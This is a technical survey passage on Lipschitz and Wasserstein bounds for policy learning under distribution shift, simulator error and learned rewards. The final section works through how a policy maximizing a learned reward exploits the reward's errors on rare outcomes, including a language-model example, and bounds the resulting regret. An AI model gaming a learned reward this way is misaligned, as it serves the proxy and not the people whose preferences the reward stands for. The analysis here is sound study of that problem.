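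A small shift in the distribution can make a quantile jump. Suppose 50.1% of patients have an outcome of 0 and 49.9% have an outcome of 1, so the median is 0. If 0.2% of patients move from 0 to 1, the median becomes 1, although W1 is only 0.002. This cannot happen if the training density is at least c around the quantile. Fang and colleagues prove that small shifts then move the quantile by at most 1/c times the Kolmogorov distance. Under W1, the triangle argument used for posted prices limits the move to √(2 · W1/c). The problem here is too few outcomes near the quantile, whereas for posted prices it was too many buyers near the price.

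If every outcome moves by the same amount, a quantile moves by that amount too. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves more generally that a criterion that distorts probabilities changes by at most 2 when every outcome moves by one unit, even if the distortion function jumps.

The variance is Lipschitz in W1 only if outcomes have a limited range. If all outcomes are 0 and one in 10,000 moves to 1,000, W1 is 0.1 and the variance rises from 0 to about 100. If instead one in a million moves to 100,000, W1 is still 0.1, but the variance rises to about 10,000. The standard deviation equals the W2 distance to the nearest point mass, so by the triangle inequality it changes by at most the W2 distance between the two distributions, even for unbounded outcomes.

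### When each person's outcome is a distribution

A person's outcome can itself be a distribution. A continuous glucose monitor records how much time a patient spends at each glucose level. Huang, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Learning for Distributional Outcomes*, study how to learn a policy from such data, for instance a rule for insulin doses.

They first combine the patients' distributions into one typical distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter. If Y_π is the outcome distribution of a randomly chosen patient under policy π, the barycenter μ(π) is the distribution μ that minimizes

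E[W2(μ, Y_π)²].

On a line, W2 is the root-mean-square distance between quantile functions, and the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of numbers is their mean. So the quantile function of the barycenter is the average of the patients' quantile functions:

μ(π)⁻¹(t) = E[Y_π⁻¹(t)] for every t.

If one patient's readings cluster around 5 and another's around 9, with the same spread, the barycenter has a single cluster around 7. Pooling all the readings would produce two clusters, a pattern that neither patient has.

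The value of a policy is U(μ(π)), which can differ from the average of the patients' individual utilities. In the paper's example, the outcome distribution has all its mass at 0 for half the population and at 2 for the other half, so the barycenter has all its mass at 1. Under the utility U(ν) = −(mean of ν − 1)², the barycenter has utility 0, the highest possible, while each person's distribution has utility −1.

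This is a serious limitation if the utility is meant to reflect individual welfare. Suppose half of patients are always at 3 mmol/L, which is dangerously low, and half are always at 13, which is too high. The barycenter is constant at 8, within the usual target range, so a utility that rewards time in that range gives the policy a perfect score. Averaging the patients' individual utilities would give it the lowest possible score, because no patient is ever in range.

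Huang, Leung and colleagues assume that U has Lipschitz constant L_U under W2. The regret of a policy is then at most L_U times the W2 distance between its barycenter and that of the best policy. To bound the regret of a learned policy π̂, they use the same decomposition as for distribution shift, with estimated barycenters μ̂(π) in place of the training distribution. Since π̂ is the best policy according to the estimates, the middle term is at most zero, and

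R(π̂) ≤ 2L_U · sup over π in Π of W2(μ̂(π), μ(π)).

### How large the regret bound is

The simplest estimator uses patients whose actual treatment agrees with π. It divides each one's quantile function by the probability of that treatment and averages over the whole sample. This requires known treatment probabilities and no hidden factors that influence both treatment and outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that does best on these estimates satisfies

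R(π̂) ≤ (2L_U M/p) · [√(2k · log(e·n·m)/n) + √(2 · log(2(J + 1)/δ)/n)] + 4L_U S/(pJ).

Here n is the number of patients, m the number of treatments, M the largest absolute value of any outcome, and p the lowest probability of any treatment for any kind of patient. The Natarajan dimension k measures how flexible the policy class is. With two treatments, it is the largest number of patients to whom the class can assign treatments in every possible combination, which is 5 for linear rules based on four characteristics. The proof checks the quantile functions at J + 1 evenly spaced points and can use any J.

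A second Lipschitz constant, S, limits how fast each person's quantile function can rise with t, which keeps errors between the J + 1 points small. This limit rules out distributions with a gap, such as that of a patient who spends half the day near 5, half near 12, and no time in between. Neither the policy nor the outcomes need to vary smoothly with patients' characteristics.

Suppose outcomes lie between −1 and 1, L_U is 1, and a trial assigns two treatments with equal probability. Regret then cannot exceed 2. The bound below is for k = 5, S = 2, J = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

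| Patients | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |

With 1,000 patients, the bound is nearly uninformative. It is also inversely proportional to p, so if some patients had only a 5% chance of receiving one of the treatments, the bound for 10,000 patients would be 6.2, far above the maximum.

A second estimator, for unknown treatment probabilities, combines estimates of these probabilities with a model of the quantile functions. The combined curve may decrease in places, so Huang, Leung and colleagues replace it with the nearest non-decreasing curve, which never increases the error. As with the similar method of Kallus and colleagues, regret still shrinks like n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, if both sets of estimates are accurate enough, but the constants are larger. In the example with 10,000 patients, with the data split into five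 parts as the method requires, the bound's main term alone is about 6.8 at the same confidence level. The guarantee describes how regret shrinks in large samples but gives little information about its size with 10,000 patients.

The paper also proves a lower bound. For any learning method, some population leads to an expected regret of at least

c · Δ · min(1, √(k/(pn))),

where c is a universal constant and Δ is the difference in utility between a good and a bad outcome distribution. The upper and lower bounds thus agree on how regret depends on n and k, apart from logarithms. They do not agree on p, since the upper bound grows like 1/p and the lower bound like 1/√p. When p is 0.01, this is a factor of 10.

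The lower bound uses the integral of the quantile function from 0 to α as its utility, which has Lipschitz constant L_U = √α under W2. This utility is linear in the quantile function, so the utility of the barycenter equals the average of the individual utilities. The hard case is therefore ordinary policy learning with one number per patient. Together, the two bounds mean that recording a whole distribution for each patient does not slow learning in large samples, at least for outcomes on a line. In higher dimensions, the barycenter has no simple formula, and Huang, Leung and colleagues leave that case open.

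### Adding a shift between training and deployment

All of these bounds concern estimation error. They compare the learned policy with the best policy for the population that produced the data, so they do not cover a change between training and deployment.

A bound for such a change follows from the paper's assumptions, although the paper does not derive it. Let μ_P(π) and μ_Q(π) be the barycenters under the two populations. The value of each policy changes by at most L_U times the distance between them, so the usual decomposition gives

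R(π̂; Q) ≤ R(π̂; P) + 2L_U · sup over π in Π of W2(μ_P(π), μ_Q(π)).

If the largest of these distances is 0.1 in the example with 10,000 patients, the bound rises from 0.62 to 0.82. More data can shrink the 0.62 but not the added 0.2.

When characteristics stay the same and each person's outcome distributions move by at most ε in W2, every barycenter moves by at most ε, because averaging quantile functions cannot increase the distance. Averaging can also reduce the distance a lot. For example, if half of patients' readings rise by 1 and the other half's fall by 1, the barycenter may not move at all. But when characteristics shift, many patients may again cross a treatment boundary, which moves the barycenter by the effect of the treatment on them.

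### Lipschitz risk functionals

Work on risk-sensitive decisions uses the same idea for outcomes that are single numbers, often with a different distance. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) call a risk functional Lipschitz if it changes by at most L times the Kolmogorov distance. They study off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new policy from records of decisions made under an old one. They estimate the cumulative distribution function of the new policy's rewards, then calculate any number of criteria from it. The error in the estimated function shrinks like n^(−1/2), and the errors in all the criteria are simultaneously at most L times as large. The variance constant of 3D² in the table comes from this paper. It can be reduced to 2D², because the W1 constant is 2D and W1 is at most D times the Kolmogorov distance.

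Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, extend this from judging policies to choosing one. Their method picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its criterion. If a policy takes an action that the old policy never took for some kind of person, the estimate can use the worst possible outcome there. The shortfall from the best policy is then of order n^(−1/2), the same order as for the mean. Only the best policy's actions need to appear often enough in the data.

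These guarantees do not carry over directly to small shifts in W1, because a slight fall in everyone's outcome can be a large shift in Kolmogorov distance, as in the pricing example. Prashanth and Bhat use W1, which also lets them handle unbounded outcomes. They show that the W1 distance between a sample and its source is rarely large if extreme outcomes are sufficiently rare. They then multiply this distance by the criterion's constant.

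The criteria of prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, are only Hölder continuous with the usual probability weights. Fang and colleagues obtain an exponent of 0.61 under Kolmogorov distance for bounded outcomes. *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025) gives exponents under W1 for other probability distortions. If the criterion replaces the probability u of exceeding each level with its square root, the exponent is 1/2. For example, an outcome that is 1 with probability u and 0 otherwise has value √u, so raising u from 0 to 0.01 moves only 1% of the mass but raises the value from 0 to 0.1.

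The exponent affects how fast an agent can learn. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that tries all the arms and then commits to a choice. Regret here is the shortfall in the criterion for the whole run, not a sum over steps. For arms that pay 0 or 1, regret after T steps is of order log T/T for the mean and for conditional value at risk, but of order √(log T/T), which shrinks more slowly, for the square-root criterion.

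Tatlı and colleagues also point out that the best strategy may be to mix arms, which is never necessary with an expected reward. Suppose one arm yields 1 with probability 0.2, another yields 1 with probability 0.8, and the goal is varied outcomes. Their criterion, the Gini deviation, equals u(1 − u), where u is the probability of getting 1. Each arm alone scores 0.16, but using both equally often gives u = 0.5 and a score of 0.25, which a policy class without randomization would miss.

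Another possible goal is to match a target distribution. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (2026) uses minus the squared W2 distance to the target as the utility. This utility is Lipschitz under W2 if outcomes are bounded. One term in the paper's bound on cumulative regret grows like T^(3/4), compared with √T for smoother utilities.

Fang and colleagues apply the criterion separately to each group of people with the same characteristics, then average the results. Their rule picks the treatment with the best estimated criterion for each group. If no estimate is wrong by more than e, regret is at most 2e. If we also know the share of people for whom the criterion differs between treatments by at most 2e, the bound is 2e times that share. With e = 0.05 and a share of 10%, the bound is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

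The proof does not depend on the source of the error, so the bound also covers deployment shift, though the paper does not state this. Suppose the rule is exactly optimal in training, and let e be the largest change in the criterion between training and deployment for any treatment and any kind of person. Regret in deployment is then at most 2e, however much the mix of people changes. This bound requires a policy class that can choose treatments freely for each kind of person.

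The choice of criterion can change the policy considerably. Fang and colleagues used data on 1,046 participants in an HIV trial to choose between two drug combinations, with the change in immune-cell count as the outcome. The rule that maximized the mean gave one combination to 98% of patients on average, while the rule that maximized the average of the worst quarter of outcomes gave it to 58%. On held-out patients, the second rule had a lower mean (45 against 54) and a slightly better worst-quarter average (−105 against −109). Both differences were smaller than the typical variation between random splits of the data.

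In sequential problems, an agent can apply a criterion at every step to the value of the next state. *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) bounds regret in this setting using the criterion's Lipschitz constants under both the Kolmogorov and W1 distances. The Kolmogorov constant limits the effect of estimation error at each step, and the W1 constant limits how much an error in later values affects earlier ones. The regret bound therefore contains the product of the W1 constants over successive steps. If the criterion is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, the W1 constant is 10, so three steps can multiply an error by up to 1,000.

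## Sequential decisions: how the dynamics multiply the Lipschitz constant

At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s′ with distribution P(· | s, a). The value V(s) of a policy is its expected total discounted reward from state s, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1.

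The agent often trains in a model such as a simulator, with dynamics P, and then acts in an environment with dynamics Q. Suppose that W1 between P(· | s, a) and Q(· | s, a) is at most ε for every state and action. If there were only one decision, the value would change by at most ε times the Lipschitz constant of the reward. With many decisions, the next state also affects all later rewards, so the bound multiplies ε by the Lipschitz constant of the value function instead. This requires the value function to be Lipschitz, and its constant can be much larger than that of the reward.

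### Why a Lipschitz reward is not enough

A ball starts near a ridge at 0, with its position x between −1 and 1. Each step doubles the ball's distance from the ridge until it reaches −1 or 1, where it stays. The reward is (1 + x)/2, which has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5.

With γ = 0.95, a ball exactly on the ridge collects a reward of 0.5 per step, for a value of 10. A ball at 0.001 reaches the right end after ten steps and has a value of about 16.3, while a ball at −0.001 rolls left and has a value of about 3.7. A simulator that puts the ball 0.002 too far to the right can therefore overstate its value by 12.7, although the immediate reward is wrong by only 0.001.

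### The Lipschitz constant of the value function

Two constants determine how steep the value function can be:

|r(s, a) − r(s̃, a)| ≤ L_r · d(s, s̃)

W1(P(· | s, a), P(· | s̃, a)) ≤ L_P · d(s, s̃)

Both compare two states under the same action. L_P limits how far apart the dynamics can send nearby states. If L_P is below 1, states move closer together. In the ridge example, L_P is 2.

Let V_k be the best achievable value with k steps left, so that

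V_(k+1)(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + γ · E_P[V_k(s′)].

If V_k has Lipschitz constant L_k, then moving from s to s̃ changes the expected next value by at most L_k · L_P · d(s, s̃). For each action, the right-hand side therefore has a constant of at most L_r + γL_P · L_k, and taking the best action cannot increase it. Starting from V_0 = 0 and repeating this step gives

L_r · (1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + …).

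If γL_P is below 1, the sum converges, and the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_V = L_r/(1 − γL_P).

With γ = 0.95 and L_r = 1, this is about 7 for L_P = 0.9, 20 for L_P = 1 and 400 for L_P = 1.05. At L_P = 1.06, γL_P exceeds 1 and the formula gives no bound.

In a 2005 paper, K. Hinderer studied when the value functions of Markov decision processes are Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved the formula above for several planning rules, including the one that always takes the best action.

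The optimal value function can be Lipschitz even when the optimal policy switches abruptly between actions, because both actions are equally good at the switching point. Under other policies, the value can jump where the action does. For example, if a car brakes only when an obstacle is at least 10 metres away, the value may drop sharply at 9.99 metres. The constants for a fixed policy must therefore describe how the reward and the dynamics vary with the state when the policy chooses the action. If the action changes by at most L_π per unit change in state, and L_r and L_P also cover changes in the action, both constants grow by a factor of at most 1 + L_π.

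### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Take a fixed policy, and let V_P and V_Q be its values under the two dynamics. The immediate reward is the same under both, so

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ · (E_P[V_P(s′)] − E_Q[V_P(s′)]) + γ · E_Q[V_P(s′) − V_Q(s′)].

The first term compares the means of one function under two distributions, so it is at most γL_Vε. The second is at most γ times the largest gap between V_P and V_Q. If D is that largest gap, then D ≤ γL_Vε + γD, and hence

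D ≤ γL_Vε/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95, L_r = L_P = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 3.8. An example from Asadi and colleagues attains it. The reward equals the state, the real state stays at 0, and the model moves the state up by 0.01 at every step. After t steps the model's reward is too high by 0.01t, and the discounted sum of these errors is exactly 3.8.

Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, bound the regret of a policy that is optimal in the wrong model. As with a single decision, the limit on the change in value counts twice, once for the chosen policy and once for the best alternative. So if π is optimal under P,

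R(π; Q) ≤ 2γL_Vε/(1 − γ).

If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to η, this adds at most 2η/(1 − γ).

The table shows both bounds for γ = 0.95, L_r = 1 and ε = 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 20, so the third row is uninformative.

| L_P | L_V | Largest change in value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 1.05 | 400 | 76 | 152 |
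| 1.06 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

Both halves of the regret bound use the model's optimal value function, so only this function has to be Lipschitz. The policy can be discontinuous, and the real dynamics don't have to be smooth. Zhou and colleagues also prove a version that uses only the real system's value function. That version helps when the model divides the states into cells and its value function jumps at the cell boundaries, but it replaces 1/(1 − γ) with 1/(1 − γ)², which makes the bound 20 times larger here.

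The bound often grows faster than linearly in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), because L_V often grows with the horizon too. When L_P = 1, L_V is L_r/(1 − γ), so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Fan and Ramadge make a similar point when they compare such bounds with ones based on total variation, which are explicitly quadratic.

### How prediction errors compound

Asadi and colleagues also bound the error in predicting the state itself. If an agent takes a fixed sequence of n actions, the W1 distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the final state is at most

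ε · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)),

where K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real dynamics. Each step adds a new error of ε and multiplies the old errors by at most K. For ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.06 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 455 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 56 | 4 million |

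This suggests limiting how steep a learned model can be. Asadi and colleagues trained neural-network models of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum, with different limits on the size of the weights. They then learned a policy inside each model and tested it in the original task. An intermediate limit worked best in both tasks, probably because a very tight limit stops the network from fitting the real dynamics, while a loose one lets errors compound.

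Another of their experiments shows that W1 is useful only if the distance between states is related to the difference in their rewards. They generated random ten-state systems and random models of them. When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, W1 predicted the error in value better than total variation or KL divergence did. When rewards were random, W1 had no advantage.

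### Average rewards and learned noise

If a system runs forever without discounting, total regret can be infinite, so Zhou and colleagues also study average cost per step. Multiplying the discounted regret bound by 1 − γ gives 2γL_Vε, which stays finite as γ approaches 1 if L_V does. For compact state spaces, they prove that regret per step is at most 2Lε, where L bounds the Lipschitz constants of both systems' optimal value functions for all γ close to 1. With L_P = 0.9 and L_r = 1, L is 10, so if ε = 0.01, regret is at most 0.2 per step. With L_P = 1, the formula for L_V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it gives no such L.

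A second theorem replaces compactness with the assumption that, whatever the state and action, the next state comes from one common distribution with at least some fixed positive probability. This limits how much the next state depends on the current one. The Lipschitz condition then applies to the relative value function, which measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another.

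Zhou and colleagues apply these bounds to models learned from data. Suppose the next state is f(s, a, w), where f is known and w is random noise, such as a gust of wind. An analyst can record n gusts and build a model that picks one at random at each step. If the real gusts have a continuous distribution, the total variation distance between the model's noise and the real noise is 1 however large n is, but the W1 distance shrinks as n grows. If f changes by at most L_f per unit of noise, ε is at most L_f times the W1 distance. Under further regularity conditions, the regret shrinks like n^(−1/2).

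### Learning a simulator

All these bounds require the model to be accurate for every state and action. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, replace the largest error with the average error in the training data. A learning algorithm tends to find and exploit whatever mistakes its simulator contains, so they look for a simulator in which no policy's value is far from its real value. For every policy in the class,

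|V(π; P) − V(π; Q)| ≤ γ · L_V · κ · (average W1 error in the data).

The coverage constant κ limits how much more often a policy can visit a state and action than they appear in the data. Visits are discounted but not averaged over time, so they add up to 1/(1 − γ), which makes κ at least 20 when γ = 0.95. With κ = 20, L_V = 20 and an average error of 0.01, the bound is again 3.8. If some policy visits a rare situation ten times as often as it appears in the data, κ is at least 200 and the bound is at least 38. If a policy reaches a situation that is missing from the data, there is no bound.

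The smoothness condition is also stronger than the one for regret. Dann and colleagues state it for the expected next value, but their proof applies duality to the value function itself, so the value function must be Lipschitz for every policy in the class. This requirement can exclude policies with abrupt rules, such as the rule that the car brakes only beyond 10 metres.

To find a simulator's weak points, Dann and colleagues define a second decision problem with the real dynamics, in which the reward at each state and action is the simulator's W1 error there. If the best policy in this problem has value E, then no policy's value in the simulator is wrong by more than γL_V E. An error of 0.01 at every step gives E = 0.2 and a bound of 3.8. If policies can encounter that error in at most a tenth of their discounted visits, the bound falls to 0.38. Searching for the best policy in this problem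 also shows where to collect more data. In experiments on a controlled two-dimensional task, the approach cut prediction error in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

Minimizing W1 can still waste effort on details that do not affect the reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television in the background showing static. A simulator that ignores the static can give every policy exactly the right value, but W1 will be large if the metric includes the pixels on the screen.

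An alternative is to train the model on errors in value. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) considers a loss equal to the largest squared error in the expected next value over a class of possible value functions. If the class contains every function with Lipschitz constant L_V, the loss equals (L_V · W1)², so minimizing it is the same as minimizing W1. But a real task has one reward function and far fewer possible value functions, and a loss that used only those could be unaffected by the static.

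### When to trust a model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study when an agent should follow the advice of a learned model of the world. For a task with H steps and no discounting, they bound the error in a policy's value by adding up, over all steps, the expected error in the reward plus

L_(t+1) · W1(P(· | s, a), Q(· | s, a)),

where L_(t+1) is the Lipschitz constant of the model's value function at the next step. They call the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable" because a small distance between states does not limit the change in a function that jumps.

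Only the bound in W1 requires smoothness. The same paper has a bound in total variation that replaces L_(t+1) with the difference between the highest and lowest values. Which bound is tighter depends on the kind of error the model makes. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and L_r = L_P = 1, both bounds are 190 times the error per step, measured in W1 for one and in total variation for the other.

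| Error of the model at each step | W1 | Bound from W1 | Total variation | Bound from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prediction is off by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1 | 190 |
| 1% of predictions are off by 100 | 1 | 190 | 0.01 | 1.9 |

The first row assumes deterministic dynamics. Since the total reward cannot exceed 20, a bound of 190 is worthless.

An agent can use these bounds to compare a new policy with its current one. As with a single decision, the new policy is certainly better if its predicted lead exceeds the sum of the two possible errors, which is 3.8 if each value may be wrong by 1.9. In an example from Zhu, Chen and colleagues, action A succeeds half the time, and action B is slightly worse than A in reality but slightly better in the model. The model ranks the two actions in the wrong order no matter how small its error is, although the resulting regret is equally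 small.

They tested this rule on three sets of tasks in which language models call software tools. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded in an average of 63% of tasks by itself, 51% when it always followed its world model, and 92% when it followed the world model only after the check. The rule estimates the size of the world model's errors from calibration data, so these results support trusting the world model selectively but do not test the Lipschitz bound.

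### Planning for the worst transitions

A designer who knows ε can also build it into the planning. Robust Markov decision processes replace each next-state distribution with a set of possible distributions, and the agent maximizes its value in the worst case. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use a Wasserstein ball around the model's prediction for each state and action. The expected next value in the planning equation then becomes

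min over Q with W(P(· | s, a), Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[V_(t+1)(s′)].

The dual that simplified robust treatment choice also reduces this minimum to a search over a single number, λ. If V_(t+1) has Lipschitz constant L_(t+1), the minimum is at most L_(t+1)ε below the ordinary expectation, so smoothness again limits how much protection lowers the value. The method does not require a Lipschitz value function. Hafsi and colleagues assume compact state and action spaces and continuous policies. When there are finitely many states and actions, a linear programme finds the worst case.

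Changing the policy also changes the worst-case dynamics, so the usual formula for improving a policy step by step no longer applies directly. Hafsi and colleagues derive a version that accounts for this. In small problems where they could compute the best robust policy exactly, their method came close to it.

Step-by-step planning works because the adversary can choose the worst distribution separately for each state, action and time. Allowing separate choices can be too pessimistic. If a simulator has the wrong friction coefficient, its errors in different states are related, but the adversary may combine the most harmful friction in one state with the opposite error in another.

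### Contact, collisions and chaos

The condition γL_P < 1 fails in many physical systems. When a ball hits the edge of a table, a tiny change in its path can decide which side it falls on, so L_P is infinite. In chaotic systems, small differences grow until they are as large as the system allows. Fan and Ramadge, who gave the example of the robot that falls after a slight push, think the value function is unlikely to be Lipschitz in general and that the assumption is hard to verify in practice.

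Even a simple grid can violate the condition. Suppose two agents are in adjacent cells, side by side, and one cell is directly below a wall. A move up succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes left or right. If both agents try to move up and neither slips sideways, the wall blocks one of them, and the distance between them grows from 1 step to 2. The average distance after the move is 1.8, above the limit of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05.

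Over a finite horizon, the sum for L_V is finite whenever L_P is finite, but it can still be large. With 20 steps, no discounting and L_r = 1, the sum is about 37 for L_P = 1.06, which may be acceptable, and about a million for L_P = 2. A finite horizon does not help if L_P is infinite.

An agent can also keep its simulated runs short and start each one from a state it has visited. Fan and Ramadge prove that these branched rollouts reduce the error in total reward. If a run continues with probability β after each step, the W1 error in the distribution of simulated states is at most βε/(1 − βK), so β replaces γ in the condition. With K = 1.2 and ε = 0.01, runs with β = 0.8 last five steps on average and have an error of at most 0.2, while β = 0.95 gives no bound. However, the starting states come from earlier policies, which may not visit the same states as the new one.

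Hölder continuity gives a bound for any finite L_P. If rewards change by at most H_r · d^α, the argument for L_V also works with d^α in place of d, and the value function has the Hölder constant

H_V = H_r/(1 − γL_P^α),

provided that γL_P^α is below 1. A small enough α always satisfies this. For the ball on the ridge, where L_P is 2, α has to be below about 0.074. The loss from a wrong model is then at most γH_Vε^α/(1 − γ), which shrinks extremely slowly with ε. For L_P = 1.2, γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1 with L_r = 1, α = 1/4 gives H_V ≈ 176. To guarantee a loss of at most 3.8, ε would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹².

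Noise can help more, because it blurs the jumps in the value function. Suppose the simulator and the real system both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the next state, and their predictions before the noise differ by at most ε. If all values lie within a range of width B, the expected next value differs by at most

Bε/(σ√(2π)),

even if the value function jumps. For B = 20, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.8. Over the whole future it allows a loss of up to 15, out of a possible 20. With ε = 0.001 the loss is at most 1.5, so this bound is useful only if the simulator's errors are much smaller than the noise.

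Feedback can remove instability. Suppose the next state is 1.2s + a and the reward is −|s|. Under the same action, the distance between two states grows by a factor of 1.2, so γL_P is 1.14 and the formula for L_V gives no bound. But an agent that can choose any a without penalty will choose −1.2s, which brings every state to 0 in one step. The optimal value is then −|s|, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the real system adds 0.01 at every step, the regret bound is 0.38, and the actual regret from state 0 is 0.19. L_P does not capture the effect of feedback because it is defined by comparing two states under the same action.

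The value function can also be smooth when the agent can easily undo a small displacement. In a grid where moves always succeed in the simulator, let d be the number of steps needed to walk from one cell to another. Zhu and colleagues mention this kind of distance for navigation in their survey of optimal transport. The agent can always walk to a neighbouring cell and continue from there, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the best values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 1. L_V is then at most 1, whatever L_P is. If 1% of moves fail in reality and leave the agent where it was, ε is 0.01 and regret is at most 0.38. The argument does not apply when a displacement cannot be undone, as when a robot falls and cannot get up.

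## Learned reward functions: error beyond the training data

The previous sections assumed that the reward function was known and only the distribution of outcomes was uncertain. Often there is no formula for the reward, such as how helpful an answer is, so developers learn a reward function from data such as human ratings. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. A policy that maximizes r̂ causes a distribution shift itself, because it produces more of the outcomes with high predicted reward, which may be rare in the data or missing from it.

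P is still the distribution of the data. Q_π is the distribution of outcomes that policy π produces, and V_r(π) is the mean of r under Q_π. The policy π̂ is the best one under r̂, and π* is the best one under r.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose 99% of a language model's answers to a question have a true reward of 0.5, and the learned reward is correct for them. The other 1% have a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 0.6. The average error over the model's answers is only 0.006, but a policy that always gives the answer with the highest learned reward has a regret of 0.5, because it gets a true reward of 0 instead of 0.5. If the bad answers were a hundred times rarer, the average error would be a hundred times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.5.

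With continuous outcomes, regret can be large even when the average error is exactly zero. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that an optimal policy may visit only outcomes that together have probability zero in the data. The learned reward can take any values on those outcomes without changing the average error, so the regret can be as large as the true reward allows.

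If the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r both have Lipschitz constant L, the error f = r̂ − r has a constant of at most 2L, so it cannot be large at one outcome and negligible at all the outcomes close to it. With L = 1, for example, an error of 0.6 at one outcome means an error of at least 0.3 at every outcome within a distance of 0.15. If the data include enough of these nearby outcomes, the problem shows up in the average error.

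### From covered outcomes to visited ones

The decomposition used for distribution shift also works with two rewards in place of two distributions:

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) = [V_r(π*) − V_r̂(π*)] + [V_r̂(π*) − V_r̂(π̂)] + [V_r̂(π̂) − V_r(π̂)].

The middle bracket is again never positive, so regret is at most the average absolute error under Q_π* plus the average absolute error under Q_π̂. The data only give this average under P.

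An ordinary coupling of Q_π and P must use all of P's mass, including outcomes that the policy never produces. Those outcomes are harmless here, so Gleave and colleagues define a relaxed Wasserstein distance, W_α(Q_π, P). It is the smallest average distance over all plans that move the mass of Q_π onto outcomes in the data, where each data outcome can receive at most α times its probability under P. For α = 1 this is the ordinary W1. For α = 2 it differs from the W2 of earlier sections, which squares distances.

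Take any such plan, and let it match a visited outcome z with a covered outcome z̃. Since f has constant 2L,

|f(z)| ≤ |f(z̃)| + 2L · d(z, z̃).

Now average over the plan. The covered outcomes appear at most α times as often as in the data, so the best plan gives

E_Q|f| ≤ α · E_P|f| + 2L · W_α(Q, P).

In a sequential problem, the outcome at step t is a transition, made up of a state, an action and the next state. Let e be the average error in the data and B(t) the larger of the relaxed distances for π̂ and π* at step t. Adding up the discounted errors of both policies gives

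V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ 2αe/(1 − γ) + 4L · Σ γ^t B(t).

The factor of 4 comes from the Lipschitz constant of f, which is 2L, and from there being two policies. With γ = 0.9, α = 1, L = 1, an average error of 0.02 and a shift of 0.05 at every step, the bound is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4. More accurate predictions on the training distribution can reduce only the 0.4.

A larger α sometimes lowers the bound. For example, the shift is 0.05 if the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 0.2 and both policies' outcomes are spread evenly over its lower half. Each outcome the policies reach is then twice as likely under them as in the data. With α = 2, the relaxed distance is zero, the bound falls to 0.8, and neither reward has to be smooth.

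When the shift term is needed, it is enough for the error f to be Lipschitz. If the true reward jumps, f can still be Lipschitz as long as the learned reward reproduces the jump exactly. If the learned reward puts the jump in a slightly different place, f jumps too.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret goes to zero as e does, even though the shift term does not, provided that the outcome space is bounded and the data have at least some minimum density everywhere. How fast regret falls depends on the dimension. For data spread evenly over [0, 1], an error of size h at one point means the average error is at least h²/(4L), because f can fall no faster than 2L. Halving the largest possible error therefore requires reducing the average error by a factor of 4, or by a factor of 2,048 in ten dimensions by the same argument.

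### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can differ a lot and still give the same ranking of policies. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking. So does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, for some function Φ. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence.

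Gleave and colleagues therefore compare rewards with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes any potential shaping, computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over the data, and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have distance 0, and a reward and its negative have distance 1. The regret bound becomes

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ 16‖r‖ · (α · EPIC/(1 − γ) + L · Σ γ^t B(t)),

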